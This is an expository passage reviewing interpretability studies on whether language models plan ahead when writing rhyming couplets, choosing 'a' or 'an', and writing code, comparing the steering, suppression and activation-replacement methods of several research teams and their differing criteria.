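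That line is good English, but it doesn't rhyme. The inserted feature overrode the main requirement of the task, so the 70% figure shows that a word inserted at the line break can control the whole line, but not that the model normally plans this way. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence about normal behaviour because it removed something the model had produced itself, and the new ending still rhymed.

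Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may have improvised the other rhymes, or the method may have missed the features. The model's weights are not public, so nobody outside Anthropic could check which explanation was right, and later researchers used open models instead.

### Steering 23 open models

Maar and colleagues used a much simpler method on 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. To steer a model from rhymes for "sick" to rhymes for "pain", they had it read 85 first lines of each kind and calculated

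steering vector = 1.5 × (average hidden state for "pain" lines − average hidden state for "sick" lines)

They took both averages at the same layer and position, such as the last word of the line. They then gave the model a new first line ending in a word that rhymes with "sick", added the vector to the hidden state at that one position, and let the model write the second line.

In nearly every model, the steered lines rhymed with the new sound about as often as ordinary lines rhymed with the original one. Words earlier in the line changed too. Gemma 2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes for "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead.

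To test whether the earlier words in a line lead towards its rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete the remaining fragment, such as "Soaring above bathed in a golden". The model no longer had a line to rhyme with, so if it still produced "light" or a word that rhymes with it more often than chance, the earlier words must have led towards such a word. This happened in all 23 models, and about as often for steered lines as for ordinary ones.

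The result is good evidence that the earlier words and the rhyme fit together, but the model may not have chosen those words for the rhyme. Lines that end in "light" or "night" are often about brightness or darkness, so the steering vector probably contains some of that meaning along with the sound. The vector could have changed the line's topic, and anyone who reads "bathed in a golden" can guess "light" from the topic.

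A smaller experiment by Maar and colleagues helps separate a planned word from a planned sound. They made a steering vector from lines that strongly suggested "night" and lines that strongly suggested "light". Because the two words rhyme, this vector can't work by changing the rhyme sound. They applied it at the line break after "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". It changed the probability of either word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B, less than they achieved by steering between rhyme sounds. They computed the vector from only a handful of lines and reported one test line, but the result suggests that these models store the rhyme sound at the line break more reliably than a particular word.

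The researchers also steered answers to questions. In every model, steering towards a noun such as "heart" and away from "eye" made "a" more common and "an" less common before the noun appeared. The vector may have changed the noun only by changing the article. An experiment with Gemma 3 27B tested this kind of explanation with a verb and a number. When asked how many of 7 keys are left after 4 are lost, the model normally answers that there "are 3". Steering it towards the answer 1 made it write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When the researchers supplied "is" without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the vector must have influenced the number by some route other than the verb. This prompt was one of the most responsive, and on most others the number rarely changed.

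### From "accountant" to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen looked more closely at how an upcoming noun affects the article before it. Their test set had 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, and 105 of them required "an". The smallest Qwen-3 models always wrote "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

As described earlier, setting the features for the coming noun to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a". The model writes "a" by default, so it uses the noun features to choose the article only when the noun requires "an".

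Any large enough disturbance might reduce a model's accuracy, so Hanna and Ameisen repeated the changes on randomly chosen features that were active at the same position. Setting random features to zero sometimes reduced accuracy, but multiplying them did not help the model choose "an". The improvement is therefore stronger evidence than the loss, because few disturbances would make a model write "an" before a vowel.

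Most of the noun features' influence on the choice between "a" and "an" passed through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an". The researchers tested this because the direction that represents "accountant" might happen to resemble the direction that the readout uses for "an". Together with a general tendency to write an article, this overlap could raise the score of "an" without the model working back from the noun. They changed the noun features while holding all the model's other features fixed, leaving only their direct effect on the output. The effects became much weaker, and multiplying the noun features now did harm as often as it helped.

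Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit written in several tokens. Hanna and Ameisen reply that they found similar features in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where "is 1 dog" is hardly a fixed phrase. They also added the noun features while the models processed unrelated children's stories. The models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it, which suggests that the features affect the article only when the sentence already calls for one.

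This is the clearest case of backward planning in an open model, but the distance is short because the noun comes immediately after the article, or after the verb in the dogs example.

### Looking back for the rhyme

Couplets require planning over a longer distance, and here Hanna and Ameisen found a different process. The Qwen-3 models represented the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, which they must do to rhyme at all, but there was little sign that it influenced most of the second line. Shortly before the second line ended, features that detect the approaching end of a line of verse became active. These features directed attention back to the first line, and the model copied the rhyme sound forward and used it to choose a word.

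The researchers tested the account by changing the features involved. Strengthening the near-end features early in the second line made most of the models rhyme more than two tokens sooner than usual. In couplets that the models had originally rhymed correctly, suppressing these features cut rhyming to below 20% in all but the smallest model. The text stayed fluent, so the loss of rhyme was not just due to general damage.

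They also replaced the rhyme sound by multiplying the original sound's features by −3 and a new sound's features by 7 at the end of the first line. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then wrote a word with the new sound about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes in the larger model. This steering also changed the words before the rhyme more than random sampling did.

To test whether those new words prepared for the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, then had the model complete each one while still steering it towards the new sound. If the steered line had been written to suit the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after it than after the original. It produced the rhyme equally often after both, so the new words apparently did not make the rhyme easier to reach.

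The largest models did show hints of adapting their wording to a word that came later. Some of their features promote a rhyme such as "night" before it is due. When the researchers activated features of this kind in children's stories, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that led to the target word, such as "had a recurring dream" for "dream". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the target word, made sense and had adapted the preceding words to the target.

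### One model that uses its line break

Ma and Rui asked at which position a model stores the rhyme it will use. Probes couldn't settle this, because they succeeded at the line break in the largest model of each of the three families. For the replacement experiments, Ma and Rui used five pairs of first lines. Most pairs differed only in their last words, which had similar meanings, such as "fright" and "fear". This was a good choice, because a change of topic can't easily explain why the model's rhyme word changes from "night" to "appear".

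The table shows how often the model switched to the other rhyme when they replaced the hidden states at every layer of one position:

| Model | Rhyme word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B kept using the rhyme word itself, whatever their line breaks contained. Gemma-3-12B shows even more clearly that a probe can predict the rhyme from information the model doesn't use to produce it. Its line break also predicted the rhyme better than the next position did, yet replacing the line break never changed the rhyme. The percentages for Gemma-3-27B add up to more than 100 because the line break gets information from the rhyme word, so replacing the rhyme word also changes what the line break contains.

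In Gemma-3-27B, replacing activations one layer at a time showed where the rhyme information moved from the rhyme word to the line break. Replacing them at the rhyme word changed the model's rhyme in the early layers but stopped working at around layer 30, as replacing them at the line break began to work. The effect at the line break peaked at layer 33, where the model switched rhymes in 63% of samples.

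That figure comes from 100 samples, 20 from each of only five pairs, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Ma and Rui therefore calculated their 95% interval by resampling whole pairs, which gave 48% to 78%. The 63% may be slightly inflated because layer 33 was the best of 62, but replacing all the layers at once, which involves no choice of layer, gave a similar result. The difference between models is much larger than the uncertainty. At the line break, no other model's interval extended above 21%.

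The researchers traced the transfer to attention heads that copy information from the rhyme word to the line break. Replacing the output of any one head had no measurable effect, but replacing the outputs of five heads together changed the rhyme in 46% of samples. In a stricter version, they changed only what those five heads had read from the rhyme word, and the rhyme changed in 57% of samples. Replacing the outputs of randomly chosen sets of heads had no effect.

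Ma and Rui also supplied the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the replacement couldn't work by changing how the line began. This makes the result stronger evidence of forward planning, but the experiment therefore couldn't show whether Gemma-3-27B would have chosen a different opening to suit the new rhyme.

### A stricter test on code

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Their criterion for planning requires a feature that promotes a later word and whose suppression both removes that word and changes the text before it. They found no such feature at any point in the line. Features that promoted "habit" mattered only when the model was about to write it, so they concluded that the model had improvised.

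The researchers applied the same test to 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and the results were unclear for the other 36. In one task, the model had to write Python code to sort a list of pairs by their second element. Python counts from zero, so the model needed to write the number 1 later in the line. Just before the model wrote a comma, a feature that promotes "1" was active. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the "1" never appeared.

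However, once the bracket is closed, there is no place left for the "1", so suppressing a feature that only promoted the comma could have had the same effect. The evidence for a plan is therefore mainly that the feature also promotes "1". Nainani and colleagues searched 20,000 to 30,000 features for each prediction, and checked whether any later token was among the ten or so that a feature promotes most. In a search that large, some features will match by chance, and the researchers acknowledge that for some of their matches, the nine other top tokens were unrelated to the task. They could test whether the sorting feature influences the "1" itself by suppressing it, forcing the model to write the comma anyway, and checking whether the model then sorts by the wrong element.

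The model's base version, which has not had additional training to follow instructions, solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it had features for both a correct and an incorrect formula, and suppressing the incorrect one led it to the right answer. This intervention is more convincing than most, because simply damaging a model rarely makes it write a correct program.

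### Why the researchers reach different verdicts

Part of the disagreement comes from testing different models. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-2-2B may handle the same couplet differently. Where two teams tested the same models in similar ways, their results mostly agree. Maar and colleagues could steer Gemma 3 27B from the line break but not the Qwen and Llama models, and Ma and Rui found the same pattern by replacing hidden states. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since steering at the line break also worked in Gemma 2 9B, while replacing the hidden state there failed in a Llama model nearly eight times as large.

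The rest of the disagreement is about what counts as a plan:

| Researchers | What they look for | Verdict on couplets |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | A word represented at the line break that shapes the line | Claude 3.5 Haiku plans, at least in some poems |
| Maar and colleagues | An earlier state that changes the rhyme, and words that lead towards it | All 23 models plan |
| Nainani and colleagues | A feature whose suppression changes the next token, a token in between and the later word | Gemma-2-2B improvises |
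| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation that causes the later word and prepares the text for it | Qwen-3 models plan forward but hardly backward |
| Ma and Rui | A position whose replacement redirects the rhyme | Only Gemma-3-27B plans at the line break |

A model might read the earlier rhyme word only when it has to produce a rhyme, and it is unclear whether that counts as planning. Suppose a model uses no rhyme information until the last word of the second line, when it attends to "fright" and outputs "night". Changing its hidden state at "fright" would change the ending, so it would pass the forward-planning test that Maar and colleagues use when they steer at the last word of the first line. It would also meet the forward condition of Hanna and Ameisen, who accept a representation of the rhyme sound at that position. But any model that can rhyme has to respond to the word it is rhyming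 with. Similarly, if the target moves in a delayed-reach task and the monkey reaches somewhere else, that shows only that the monkey uses the target.

By the standard of the motor experiments, steering at the rhyme word changes the cue, and a model that uses the cue only late is remembering rather than preparing. Steering at the line break is a better test because the line break has no sound of its own, so if changing it changes the rhyme, the model must have put the information there. That information may still be only a copy of the sound. In Gemma, steering between "night" and "light", which rhyme, has a weak effect, which suggests that the sound is much of what the line break contains. The evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku points to particular words.

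The other question is whether the words in between must change. A model could settle on "night" at the line break and then write "and then she saw the", which would suit "light" equally well. Ma and Rui would count this as a plan, but it would not meet the other teams' full criteria. Requiring changes in between is too strict for testing whether the model has already chosen its ending. But testing whether a model can work towards a hidden goal requires finding out whether it chooses earlier steps to suit a later one, and a stored ending that influences nothing else is little evidence of that.

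Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen also disagree about whether the earlier words of the second line lead towards the rhyme. Both tested Qwen-3 models, but Maar and colleagues found that these words do, while Hanna and Ameisen found that they barely do. The tests differ in sensitivity. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the words of the second line could influence the ending. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer the model strongly towards the new rhyme, which could have hidden a small contribution from the words in between. But removing the first line makes it easier to mistake a shared topic for preparation. Both results fit a model whose earlier words make the rhyme slightly more likely, for reasons that may have little to do with planning.

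### When the intervention creates the effect

Replacing a hidden state can put a model in a condition that no text would produce. After Ma and Rui replace the hidden state at the line break, the model can still read "fright" in the first line, but the line break now contains information computed from "fear". The model's response shows how it handles a conflict that doesn't arise normally. Ma and Rui acknowledge that more experiments are needed to tell whether the model normally uses the information at the line break or is influenced by it only when someone replaces it.

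Intervening too strongly creates a similar problem. Hanna and Ameisen found that excessive steering could make a model write the target word where it didn't fit, or write only that word. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed one feature too strongly, the model repeatedly wrote "the". Their test for planning required the later word to disappear, and it did, but the rest of the normal text disappeared too, so they recorded such cases as unclear.

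A feature's usual range helps in judging what an intervention on it shows. Suppose a "night" feature varies between 0 and 8 in ordinary couplets, and its value at a certain line break is 4. Raising it to 8 tests how the model behaves in a state it sometimes reaches by itself. Multiplying it by 7 gives 28, far outside that range. If the rhyme changes only at 28, the experiment has shown that the feature can force a word, but not that it normally determines one. Hanna and Ameisen picked their multipliers of −3 and 7 by trying different values, so the 40% success rate describes what these features can do when their values are changed by a large amount.

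Damage can also look like the loss of a plan. When there are only two options, a mouse that has lost its plan and a mouse that is generally confused will both choose correctly half the time, so silencing can't easily distinguish the two. Couplets have many possible endings. If a confused model picked at random from ten equally common rhyme sounds, it would produce the researcher's chosen sound 10% of the time. Redirecting the rhyme to a chosen sound in 63% of cases is therefore much better evidence of a plan than making the original rhyme disappear.

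Random changes provide a further check if the comparison is fair. As a baseline, Hanna and Ameisen changed an equal number of random features. But if the "accountant" features were more active than the random ones, multiplying both sets by five would have moved the hidden state further for "accountant". A stricter baseline would match the size of the change and include features for other nouns that take "an" or "a". Ma and Rui replaced hidden states with zeros and with states from an unrelated sentence about the weather, and both replacements produced the other rhyme occasionally at most. They reported these controls only for the rhyme word, not for the line break, where the claim about planning matters most. The random attention heads partly make up for the missing controls.

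### When the plan has a backup

An intervention that has no effect can be just as misleading. Suppose a model stores a rhyme in two places, and either copy is enough to produce it. Deleting only one would leave the rhyme intact, so a researcher who tried each separately might conclude that neither matters. The researcher would have to delete both to see what they do.

Maar and colleagues prevented later positions in Gemma 3 27B from attending to the rhyme word, to the line break, or to both. The model could no longer rhyme well when both were blocked. It still rhymed when only one was blocked, and its lines still led towards the rhyme, though less reliably than when nothing was blocked.

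This was the same model in which Ma and Rui could redirect most rhymes from the line break. The two results are compatible because the model usually uses a new rhyme inserted at the line break, but can still rhyme when the line break is blocked by going back to the rhyme word, much as the mouse's plan recovered with help from the other side of the brain.

A backup might also explain some of the negative results. Ma and Rui found no effect from any single attention head, and would have missed the transfer if they had stopped there. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that if several features had carried the plan in their animal stories, they would have needed to change all of them. The line-break results in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B are harder to explain this way. If the models read the rhyme from both places, putting a different rhyme at one of them should at least sometimes have changed the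 ending, but it did so in only 1% or 2% of samples.
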